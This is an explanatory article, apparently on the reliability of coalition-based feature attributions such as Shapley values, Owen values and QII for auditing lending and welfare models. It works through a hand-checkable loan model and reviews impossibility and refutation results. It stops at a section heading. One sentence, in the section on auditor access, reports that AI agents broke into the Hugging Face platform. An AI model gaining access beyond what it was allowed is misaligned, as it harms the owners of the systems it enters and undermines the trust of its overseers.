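# Can coalition-based feature attributions be trusted when auditing model decisions?

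## What an audit asks and how coalition attributions are computed

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine learning model by giving each of the model's inputs, or features, a score. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 55 points and a reference applicant 50. An attribution divides the 5-point difference among income, postcode and the model's other features. Many common methods compute their scores from coalitions. A coalition is a set of features that keep the applicant's own values while the remaining features take values from other cases. The formulas for the scores come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earn together.

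These methods suit auditors because they work even when nobody outside the company can see the model's internals. But a score for one feature can hide an effect that two features have jointly, so some methods look at features in groups. Owen values still score each feature, but they divide the credit first between groups that the analyst fixes in advance and then among the features in each group. Harsanyi dividends isolate the effect that appears only when several features are present together, and Shapley interaction indices summarise joint effects as scores for small sets of features. Whether an auditor can rely on any of these methods depends on what the auditor wants to know and what the method measures.

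### Audits and hidden decision criteria

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. It gives the usual definition of an AI audit, which is an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, made to hold someone to account. Independent means that the assessors work separately from the team that built the system, though the same company may employ both. Auditors have to decide which harm to look for and which standard applies, then take measurements, then bring the result to the company, a regulator or the public. Feature attribution is part of the measurement step.

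*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, uses this definition and warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. A method that scores a harmful input as harmless could lead to audit washing.

The auditor of a decision model is often looking for a hidden decision criterion, a rule the model applies that its owner has not declared or does not know of. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, that a model used by the lender Earnest Operations relied on the average default rate at an applicant's educational institution, that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. The office also alleged that a "Knockout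 Rule" automatically denied applications on the basis of immigration status, and that the company sent applicants inaccurate notices about the reasons for adverse decisions. A lender that has never tested for an effect may not know of it, and applicants cannot learn of it from inaccurate notices.

A criterion of this kind can depend on more than one input. Lighthouse Reports examined a model that Rotterdam had used since 2017 to flag welfare recipients for fraud investigations, and found that it had 315 inputs, including language skills and neighbourhood. Any of the 49,455 possible pairs of inputs could affect the model's output in a way that neither input does alone.

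Access also affects what an auditor can find. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) treat an audit as estimating an attribute of a model. They vary the auditor's view of the model's internals, the number of queries allowed, and the size of the network the auditor can train to make the estimate. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals for estimating the gap in average predictions between two population groups. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input.

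Coalition attributions need only black-box access, which *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) defines as complete control of the inputs and a full view of the outputs. Auditors do not always have this access. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

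### A loan model with one hidden rule

A model small enough to check by hand shows what is at stake. It has three inputs, each either 0 or 1. I is 1 for an applicant with a high income. P is 1 if the applicant's postcode carries a flag, and L is 1 if the application came in on a minority-language form. The model computes

Score = 50 + 20I + 15P − 30PL

and the lender approves any application that reaches 60. The reference case, against which every comparison runs, is (0,0,0): no high income, no flag, standard form. Only eight different applicants are possible.

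| Income I | Postcode flag P | Language form L | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 | approved |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 65 | approved |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | approved |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | approved |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 35 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 55 | refused |

The hidden criterion is the term −30PL, which subtracts 30 points from the score of an applicant who has both the flag and the minority-language form. It affects decisions more than the formula suggests. When the postcode has a flag, every applicant with the standard form gets the loan and every applicant with the minority-language form is refused, whatever their income. Income alone decides the outcome when the postcode has no flag. The applicant to audit is (1,1,1), who has a high income, scores 55 and is refused.

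### Three questions about one feature

An auditor may want to know whether a feature changed this particular decision. A direct query test answers that by running the model again on a changed input and comparing the outputs. Without the postcode flag, the refused applicant scores 70 and gets the loan. With the flag but the standard form, the applicant scores 85 and also gets the loan. Taking away the high income lowers the score to 35, and the applicant is still refused. The postcode flag and the form therefore each changed the decision, but the income did not.

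*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) bases its whole audit on this test. The audit flags a hiring decision when neutralising the protected proxies, meaning inputs that can stand in for a protected attribute, changes the outcome. It takes two queries per decision, and every flag is backed by a concrete case in which the outcome changed. However, the audit detects only influence from proxies that someone has listed.

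Whether the model uses a feature anywhere is harder to establish. One changed output is enough to show that it does, but a claim that it does not must hold for every input the model might receive. In the loan model, switching the form's language has no effect on applicants without a postcode flag, whose outputs stay at 50 or 70. An auditor whose sample happened to contain only these applicants would wrongly report that the model does not use language.

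An auditor may also ask whether a feature matters only in combination with others. The language form does, since it has no effect unless the postcode flag is present. The postcode flag has an effect of its own, adding 15 points with the standard form, but it subtracts 15 points with the minority-language form. These questions can have different answers for the same input. The model uses income, which adds 20 points for every applicant who has it, whatever their other features, but income did not change the decision under audit.

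### Coalitions, reference data and the coalition table

Attribution methods begin by asking what the model would give if it had only some of the applicant's information. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so something has to fill the gap. That something comes from the reference data, the cases whose values replace a feature when the method treats it as absent (many papers write "baseline" or "background"). For a coalition S, the value function is

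v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where f is the model, x_S stands for the applicant's values on the features in S, X_rest for values from the reference data on all the others, and E for the average over those reference cases. Other definitions of absence exist and can give different values whenever features are correlated, so the choice of reference data is part of the method.

In the loan model, the reference data consist of the single case (0,0,0), so the average has one term. The coalition of income and language form keeps I = 1 and L = 1 and sets P to 0, so v({I,L}) = f(1,0,1) = 70. The coalition table lists v(S) for every coalition. The audited applicant has a 1 wherever the reference case has a 0, so in this example the table is the same as the list of eight outputs above. But for most applicants and most models, the coalition table covers only a tiny part of what the model can do.

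The table doubles in size with each added feature. Three features make 8 coalitions and twenty make 1,048,576, and the value of each coalition is an average over the reference data. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond twenty features. The Rotterdam model has 315 inputs, which make a 95-digit number of coalitions, so any such calculation has to use a sample of them.

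Filling in the table also requires running the model on records of people who do not exist. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017) give the example of medical records of men and women, where swapping values between records may require the model to classify a pregnant man. The model's output for such a record may not have any bearing on how it classifies actual patients.

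### From the table to Shapley values

The Shapley value turns the table into one score per feature. Start from the reference case, add the applicant's features one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when each one comes in. Then average over all possible orders. As a formula, with n features in all,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change that i brings to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

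Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule satisfying a short list of conditions, or axioms. Textbooks today usually give four:

- Completeness (efficiency, in game theory): the scores add up to the applicant's output minus the reference average.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same change to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that changes no coalition's value gets zero.
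- Additivity: if one table is the entry-by-entry sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Shapley's own list has three conditions, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because the efficiency condition covers both completeness and null player.

The axioms' authority outside game theory is debatable. Datta and colleagues find that additivity "makes little intuitive sense" for the influence of inputs, though players dividing money from two ventures may well want it. Datta and colleagues instead justify the Shapley value with a later theorem by H. P. Young, which replaces additivity and the null-player condition with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a feature changes every coalition's value by at least as much in one table as in another, its score in the first table should be at least as high.

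The refused applicant's three features can be added in six orders. In the order income, postcode, language, the score starts at 50, rises to 70 with income, rises to 85 with postcode and drops to 55 with language. The other five orders work the same way.

| Order of adding | Change from I | Change from P | Change from L |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, P, L | +20 | +15 | −30 |
| I, L, P | +20 | −15 | 0 |
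| P, I, L | +20 | +15 | −30 |
| P, L, I | +20 | +15 | −30 |
| L, I, P | +20 | −15 | 0 |
| L, P, I | +20 | −15 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 0 | −15 |

The scores sum to 5, which is 55 minus 50, as completeness requires. The subset formula also gives the postcode a score of zero, the sum of 15 × 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 15 × 1/6 for joining the income, −15 × 1/6 for joining the language form and −15 × 1/3 for joining both.

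The postcode gets a score of zero, yet removing its flag lifts the applicant from 55 to 70 and turns the refusal into an approval. The calculation is correct. The flag adds 15 points in the three orders where it comes before the form. In the three where it comes after, the joint penalty of 30 turns that bonus into a loss of 15, so the average is zero. The null-player axiom requires a zero score for a feature that never matters, but it also allows one for a feature that matters a good deal.

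*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to scoring rules of this kind, uses the name counterfactuality for the property an auditor would have wanted here. A score with this property is positive if removing the feature from the full set lowers the output, zero if removing it changes nothing, and negative if removing it raises the output. The Shapley value does not have this property in general. It does when every added feature always raises the value, but in the loan model, adding the form to the flag does not raise it.

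A simpler rule, the leave-one-out score, does have this property. It is the output with all features present minus the output with one removed. For the refused applicant, it gives 20 for income, −15 for the postcode and −30 for the form. These add up to −25 instead of the 5 that completeness requires, so the scores can't be read as shares of the result. Leave-one-out can also miss features that affect the output. Naudot and colleagues construct a table over three features in which two each produce an output of 1 when present alone, while every other coalition gives 0. Removing any one feature from the full set leaves the output at 0, so all three features score zero.

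### Faithful to the table, faithful to the model

An attribution can be faithful in two senses. It is faithful to the table of masked outputs v(S) if it reproduces the outputs the model gives when reference values replace some of the features. It is faithful to the model if it correctly describes what the model does when real inputs change. People who praise a method as "faithful" often don't say which sense they mean, and an auditor needs to know.

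Even Shapley values for single features can fail to reproduce the table. Sarpong and Commey describe the form that such methods share, which starts with the reference output and adds the score of each feature present. For the refused applicant, the sum starts at 50 and adds 20 for income, 0 for the postcode and −15 for the form. The result is right for four of the eight coalitions, including the empty and the full one, where completeness guarantees it. For the other four (the postcode alone, the form alone, and either of them together with income), it is 15 points too low. Scores for pairs of features can correct these errors, which is the main attraction of methods that go beyond single features.

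An attribution can reproduce every coalition value and still be unfaithful to the model. Suppose a different applicant, (1,0,1), has a high income, no postcode flag and the minority-language form, scores 70 and gets the loan. Since this applicant and the reference case both have P = 0, replacing the postcode never changes anything. Every coalition that contains income has the value 70, and the rest have 50. Scores of 20, 0 and 0 for income, postcode and language reproduce all eight entries exactly, leaving nothing for any pair or group of features to explain. As a description of the model, these scores would imply that postcode and language play no part in it, yet flagging this applicant's postcode would lower the score to 55 and lead to a refusal. The coalition table contains no evidence of the hidden rule, so no method that uses only the table can find it, however it groups the features.

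For the applicant (1,1,1), the table contains every possible input to the loan model, so a complete description of the table is a complete description of the model. This never happens with hundreds of features and many values for each. Faithfulness to the model also concerns only what the model computes from a changed input. If an applicant actually moved house, their income and other features might change along with the postcode. Sarpong and Commey count confusing attributions with causal effects among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

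### Where auditing by coalitions came from

Researchers used game theory to explain models before 2017, when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the method that made Shapley values standard in machine learning. Sarpong and Commey trace this use to Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who divided the difference between an expected output and a particular prediction among the features. A group at Carnegie Mellon University made the link to auditing.

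In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) studied how to identify which features drive an unknown classifier from only a set of its decisions. They found that additivity, combined with a null-player condition and a strong form of symmetry, forces every score to zero in that setting. They therefore replaced additivity with another axiom and derived a count of how often changing a feature's value changes the outcome. The count requires pairs of records that differ in only one feature. Real data contain few such pairs, and Sliwinski and colleagues note that the measure could therefore be zero.

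Quantitative Input Influence (QII) addressed the shortage by constructing the missing records and querying the model on them. Its simplest version measures the influence of one input by replacing it with random draws from the data, keeping the other inputs fixed, and measuring how much a quantity of interest changes. The paper's example is a moving company that hires by algorithm, where gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated. The classifier approves 20 percent of women. Randomising gender leaves that figure unchanged, while randomising lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20 percent, so the classifier is using lifting ability.

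Standard measures of association, such as mutual information, cannot make this distinction. Datta, Sen and Zick trained income classifiers on census data with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression, removing gender barely changed the mutual information between gender and outcome (from 0.045 to 0.043) but reduced QII from 0.036 to exactly zero.

Changing one input at a time is not enough to measure influence. If a classifier says yes only to people who are both old and rich, changing just the age or just the income of someone young and poor doesn't change the outcome, but changing both does. For more than half of the 19,537 people in the census data, every input had zero influence when changed alone. The paper therefore defines Set QII, the change in the quantity of interest when random draws replace a whole set of inputs together, and Marginal QII, the further change when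 one more input joins the set.

When the reference case replaces random draws in the loan model, the postcode's influence on the refused applicant's score is −15 and the form's is −30. Their joint influence is also −15, because the form has no effect once the flag is gone. The separate influences sum to −45 rather than −15, which gives an auditor a reason to examine the combination.

Datta, Sen and Zick ran a first test of the approach by planting a known criterion in the decisions. They assigned ZIP codes to people at random, declared a fraction of the codes discriminatory, and automatically rejected everyone in the protected group who lived there. In the census data, where that group was defined by sex, the influence of sex rose almost in line with the fraction. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because the measure counted how often changing an input changed the outcome in either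 direction, so opposite effects could not cancel.

The personal reports in the same paper use a signed measure and condense it into one Shapley value per input. In one report, a predictive policing model had classified a man as likely to have an arrest record, although he had no history of drug use or smoking. The report listed race, age and gender as the most influential inputs, which is what an overseer would need to know. Condensing the refused loan applicant's values (−15, −30, and −15 for the pair) in the same way would give a postcode score of zero.

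## What has been proved against single-feature scores

The postcode flag in the constructed loan model scores zero because its two opposite effects cancel. Proofs published since 2022 show that the problem is general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, no rule for reading Shapley values is guaranteed to beat guessing at questions about how the output responds to one feature. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses logic instead of statistics to show that, in some models, a feature that matters to a prediction has a Shapley value of zero, while a feature that cannot matter to it has a value above zero.

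### Audit questions as hypothesis tests

Bilodeau and colleagues study what a model does near one input. An applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted disease. People use attribution scores to answer such questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

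The paper turns each question into a hypothesis test about one person, one feature, and a distance δ within which the feature may move. The null hypothesis is one way the model could behave within that range, such as its output staying constant, and the alternative is another, such as its output rising. The auditor sees only the attribution scores and applies a rule to them. The rule can be as simple as "reject the null if the score exceeds 5" or arbitrarily complex, and it can be randomized.

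Two numbers measure how good a rule is:

- Specificity is the probability that the auditor keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, taken for the model on which the rule does worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the auditor rejects the null when the alternative is true, again for the worst model.

If the null hypothesis is that the model ignores a feature, an auditor with low specificity often wrongly concludes that the model uses the feature, and one with low sensitivity often fails to detect that it does. An auditor who ignores the scores and rejects the null with probability τ has specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ. The two always add up to 1, which is what the paper means by random guessing.

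The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values satisfy completeness, and their linearity follows from the additivity and null-player axioms. Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's rate of change along a straight line from the reference case to the audited input, also has both properties under mild conditions. The proof applies to Shapley values that fill in absent features from the reference data regardless of the features present, as the value function v(S) above does. The authors expect a similar result for versions that take correlations into account but have not proved one.

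The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the reference data include values of the feature outside the range under study. This nearly always holds, since one training record outside the range is enough. The second is that the feature can take values throughout the range, so the theorem is about continuous features. According to the paper, the proof also carries over to discrete features with more than a few values. The loan model's yes-or-no inputs do not qualify, and the postcode's zero score is a separate problem.

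The second assumption is that the models the owner might have include some that behave in the way under test inside the range and are piecewise linear (made of straight segments) outside it. Neural networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, compute piecewise linear functions, and large enough ones can compute any such function. Linear regression does not meet this assumption, and most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly.

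Under these assumptions, for every rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Suppose a rule based on a feature's score flags the feature with probability at least 0.9 for every model that uses it. Then for some model that ignores the feature, the rule leaves it unflagged with probability at most 0.1. An auditor could match this worst-case performance without computing any scores.

### How opposite models get the same score

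A second lender's model illustrates the proof. It scores applicants on income alone, in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 60 points. The applicant earns 50, the reference case earns 20, and the question is how the output responds to incomes between 45 and 55. Here are two models the lender might have, each linear between the points given.

| Income | 20 (reference) | 45 | 50 (applicant) | 55 |
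|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

Income is the only feature in use, so by completeness its score is the applicant's output minus the reference output, which is 55 − 50 = 5 under both models. Under model A, a raise of 5 gets the applicant the loan. Under model B, the same raise lowers the output to 50, and the applicant would have done better to earn less. An auditor who reads a score of +5 as "more income helps" is right about model A but wrong about model B, and can't tell from the score which model the lender has.

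The trick also works in the other direction. If model A stays the same between 45 and 55, but the line below 45 rises to 70 points as income falls to 20, the score for income becomes 55 − 70 = −15, even though the applicant's situation has not changed. These examples involve no second feature, so the cause differs from the cancellation in the loan model. The score compares the applicant with a distant reference case, and the model's behavior there need not be related to its behavior near the applicant.

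The general proof follows the same steps. Let g be the behaviour wanted near the applicant's value x. Build a function f that equals g inside the range and continues outside it as a straight line whose slope is free to choose. If other features are present, linearity allows f to be scored on its own. Completeness then fixes the score at

φ = g(x) − E[f(X)],

where X is the feature's value in the reference data. The first term depends only on the local behaviour. The second depends on the slope, because some of the reference data lie outside the range, and a suitable slope gives the average any value one likes. So any local behaviour can go with any score.

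The proof of the inequality uses two models with a score of zero, one that satisfies the null hypothesis and one that satisfies the alternative. Because the scores are equal, the auditor's rule rejects the null with the same probability, h, in both cases. Specificity is then at most 1 − h and sensitivity at most h, so their sum is at most 1. The paper extends the construction to several features that change together, which matters for methods that score groups of features.

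The theorem is a worst-case result over models. It rules out a guarantee based on the score alone, but it does not show that any particular score is wrong, and scores may still be informative about the networks people actually train. To draw a conclusion from a score, the auditor has to add an assumption about which models the owner could have built. An auditor who suspects a hidden decision criterion has little basis for assuming that the model is simple.

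An auditor can still answer these questions. For a small enough range, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with the feature at the applicant's value) distinguishes a flat model from a sensitive one with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. Over wider ranges, an auditor can query the model repeatedly, and the number of queries needed depends on how sharply the model's output can change.

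### Average cases and trained networks

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at an average. They took the one-feature models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and asked whether the output is rising at x = 1, which it is when a exceeds 1/n. If xⁿ averages m and x averages zero in the reference data, the score is a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds 1/(1 − m). The derivation uses the condition that x averages zero, although the stated result omits it.

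If m lies between one half and one, the first threshold is at most one half and the second is above 2. For every a between the two thresholds, the output rises but the score is negative. If a is standard normal, it falls between one half and 2 with probability 0.286, so the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time, though always less than half. These models are too simple to meet the theorem's second assumption, so the failure does not require the flexibility of a neural network. How often it occurs depends on the distribution of a and on where the reference data lie.

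The experiments used neural networks trained in the ordinary way on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins and abalone) and three standard image datasets. For each dataset, ten networks were trained from different random starting points, and 20 test records were audited per network. The two questions were whether raising a feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. The correct answers came from moving one feature at a time across a range of 10 percent of its spread on either side and recording the output at 20 points. To answer the questions from the scores, the signed score was compared with a threshold for the first and its absolute size with a threshold for the second. Forty thresholds were tried to trace the trade-off between false alarms and hits.

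SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The results for Integrated Gradients also changed with the reference input, and an input of all zeros generally did worse than one made of each feature's lowest value. On tabular data, simpler local methods sometimes did much better, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the model's outputs for nearby inputs. On images, every method was close to chance.

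The results were similar for ranges from 1 to 50 percent of a feature's spread, so they are not limited to small changes. This matters because a test of small changes alone could favour the gradient over SHAP, which measures the distance from a reference average. A more serious limitation is that the SHAP scores were estimated by sampling, and for images by blocking out whole patches of pixels, so some of the error may come from the estimates. The experiment also leaves out categorical features, such as a postcode flag. The credit data are the closest match for an auditor of tabular decision models, but they are one dataset, with networks that were right 80 percent of the time.

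### A feature that cannot matter and scores highest

Huang and Marques-Silva ask which features belong in a reason for a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at the person's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if dropping any one feature makes it insufficient. Each irreducible set can be written as a rule. The only rule for the refused applicant (1,1,1) in the loan model is "if the postcode has a flag and the form is in a minority language, refuse". A feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one such rule, and irrelevant otherwise.

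Relevant features can also be defined as those that appear in at least one minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to overturn it. By this definition, postcode and form are relevant to the refusal and income is irrelevant. Yet income has the largest Shapley value of the three, and postcode has a Shapley value of zero.

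The two researchers found such cases by accident. They were checking the SHAP software against exact Shapley values on six small datasets with yes-or-no features, and it ranked all features correctly in only 113 of 3,200 cases. They then compared the exact values with the rules and found that the exact values disagreed with the rules too.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example function with four features, each 0 or 1. The function outputs 1 when x₄ is 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The input to explain is (1,1,1,1), where the output is 0 because x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1.

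As long as x₁, x₂ and x₃ stay at 1, the output is 0 whatever x₄ is. If any of them is free to change, the output can become 1, and keeping x₄ at 1 does not prevent that. So the only irreducible set is {x₁, x₂, x₃}, and x₄ is irrelevant.

The paper computes Shapley values by defining a coalition's value as the average output over all inputs that match the explained input on the coalition's features, each counted equally. The effect of adding x₄ depends only on how many of the other three features are already in the coalition.

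| Others already in the coalition | Average before adding x₄ | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, x₄ is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its score is the plain average of the four changes, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four scores must add up to −3/16, the output minus the overall average, so the other three features total −23/64, or about −0.12 each. The only irrelevant feature, x₄, therefore has the largest score in absolute terms.

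The paper proves that such functions exist for every number of features from four upwards, and it has similar proofs for relevant features that score zero. These proofs do not establish how often an auditor would meet the problem. The paper also gives minimum counts of the functions affected. These counts are very large, but even the largest is only about the square root of the number of all functions with that many features, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows.

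In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two decision trees published by others and counted the inputs for which some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. This happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of 486 in a textbook tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. In decision diagrams that they built from five public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 percent of the inputs tested. The problem is therefore not confined to contrived functions. However, all these counts treat every combination of feature values as equally likely, which is not true of real patients and applicants.

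A feature that alone determines a model's output can have a Shapley value of 0, whether the features are discrete or continuous. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two features that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first is 0, it outputs −1/2 or 3/2, depending on the second. At the input (1,1), the first feature alone determines the output, yet its Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 1/4. The paper also gives a version with continuous inputs, in which the output has no jumps and a limit on how steep it can get, and the first feature's Shapley value is still 0.

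### The dispute over relevance

Whether a positive score for an irrelevant feature is misleading depends on the question being asked. In the four-feature example, x₄ cannot change the output at (1,1,1,1), but the function does use it. At (1,1,0,1) the output is 1, and switching x₄ off makes it 0. The score of 0.17 is therefore useful to someone looking for every criterion in the model. The same is true of income's score in the loan model, because income counts for every applicant, although it could not have changed the refused applicant's outcome.

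The meningitis tree has such a case. For one patient without petechiae (small red spots on the skin), age combined with either vomiting or place of residence guarantees the prediction. Petechiae are irrelevant, but they score −0.14, about three times as much in absolute terms as vomiting or residence. For another patient, having petechiae guarantees the same prediction on its own. The negative score correctly reflects that the first patient lacked a sign that would have guaranteed the prediction, but it poorly explains why the tree decided as it did.

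Huang and Marques-Silva reject the reply that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Advocates of Shapley values had promised that a feature without influence on the prediction would get a score of zero, and that promise fails on any ordinary reading of "influence". Huang and Marques-Silva concede that the earlier work never defined the word. The scores still satisfy the null-player axiom, since x₄ changes the value of several coalitions. The disagreement is therefore about what readers will take a score to mean, not about the mathematics.

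The reply is much weaker for the opposite error, in which a relevant feature scores zero. An auditor who dismisses the postcode because it scores zero misses half of the hidden criterion, and that omission is harmful under any definition.

Another reply is that the counterexamples depend on the value function, and in the loan model they do. The table gives Shapley values for the same refused applicant under four value functions. A coalition's value is either the score in points or the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), and values for absent features come either from the single reference case (0,0,0) or from all possible applicants with equal weight.

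| Output | Absent features from | Income | Postcode | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | the reference case | 20 | 0 | −15 |
| Score | all applicants | 10 | −3.75 | −11.25 |
| Decision | the reference case | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Decision | all applicants | 0.125 | −0.25 | −0.375 |

Only the last row ranks both relevant features above income, and even there income does not score zero. With the single reference case, the postcode scores zero whichever output is used. This fits Huang and Marques-Silva's remark that, in their first experiments, errors for yes-or-no classifiers were far more frequent with such reference cases than with averages over all inputs. Changing the value function can remove a particular counterexample, but an auditor who does not know the rule in advance cannot tell which row to believe.

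### Corrected scores

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a better value function would be a practical remedy. For one class of logical circuits, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm can compute a score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features unless P = NP. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva kept the Shapley formula, blamed the failures solely on the value function, and proposed several replacements for it.

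The corrected version of these scores gives a coalition of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the idea from the Shapley–Shubik index of voting power, where a coalition of voters either has enough votes to win or does not. For models that output a number, the analyst chooses how large a change counts as a different prediction. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

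For the refused applicant, a coalition guarantees the refusal when it contains both the postcode and the form. Whichever of the two joins second raises the value from 0 to 1, so each scores 0.5 and income scores 0, which matches the hidden criterion exactly. The corrected scores also do better on the harder case of the approved applicant (1,0,1), whose Shapley values showed no trace of the rule. Income guarantees that approval only together with an unflagged postcode, so income and postcode now score 0.5 each. The form still scores 0, but the auditor can now see that the postcode matters, because the new value function covers every input the model could receive, not only mixtures of the applicant with a reference case.

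The corrected scores always add up to 1, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them. But they no longer give the direction of a feature's effect or its size in points, so they cannot show that the flag helps with one form and hurts with the other. And since a guarantee has to hold for every possible input, a feature can count as relevant because of combinations that no real applicant has.

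The bigger obstacle is the computation needed to check guarantees. Létoffé and colleagues know of no fast exact method. Their program, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling orders of features. If it has access to the model's internals, it can sometimes prove that a coalition guarantees the prediction. For complex models, it only checks the coalition against a sample of records. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", but the average agreement ranged from 0.84 on the small iris dataset to zero on images of digits. The comparison doesn't show which ranking better reflects a model, because neither was tested against known rules.

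An auditor with only black-box access would have to rely on the sampled version, where a "guarantee" means that no record in the sample contradicts it. Suppose the sample for the loan model contains every kind of applicant except (1,1,1). Every high-income applicant in it gets the loan, so income alone appears to guarantee approval. For the applicant (1,0,1), income then scores 1 and postcode and form score 0, so the scores again fail to show the hidden rule.

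## Choosing the reference data, the feature encoding and the model copy

The refused applicant's scores depended on the value function, although the loan model never changed. Before computing any score, an auditor has to choose that function, how to represent features such as age, and which trained copy of the model to examine. These choices affect Owen values, Harsanyi dividends and interaction indices as well as single-feature scores, because all of them are computed from the same coalition table.

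### Absent features and correlation

The value function used so far fills in absent features from the reference data without regard to the features present. Researchers call it interventional, because it amounts to setting some of the model's inputs by hand and leaving the others as they usually occur. The conditional value function fills in absent features only from cases that match the applicant on the features present:

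v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The two agree when features are independent, but can give different scores for the same model and person when features are correlated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that uses only one of its two inputs.

The example also applies to lending. Suppose a model computes 50 + 20I, where I is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and ignores the postcode. Half of the applicants in the reference data have a high income and live in area A, and the other half have a low income and live in area B. The average score is 60. An applicant from area A with a high income scores 70, and the coalition values are as follows.

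| Features kept | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 60 |
| income | 70 | 70 |
| postcode | 60 | 70 |
| both | 70 | 70 |

The two versions differ in the third row, where only the postcode is kept. The interventional version draws incomes from all applicants and gets the overall average, while the conditional version draws them only from area A, where everyone has a high income. The interventional Shapley values are therefore 10 for income and 0 for postcode, and the conditional ones are 5 each. If the correlation is weaker, with 80 percent of people in area A and 20 percent in area B having a high income, the conditional values are 7 for income and 3 for postcode.

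The conditional version gives credit to an input that the model never uses. The null-player axiom still holds because it applies to the table, not the model.

A second model, which adds 20 points for area A and ignores income, has the same conditional table when income and area match perfectly, so its conditional scores are the same too. Querying both models on a single high-income applicant from area B is enough to distinguish them, because the first model gives 70 and the second gives 50. The interventional version includes queries about such applicants, although the reference data contain none.

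### The question each version answers

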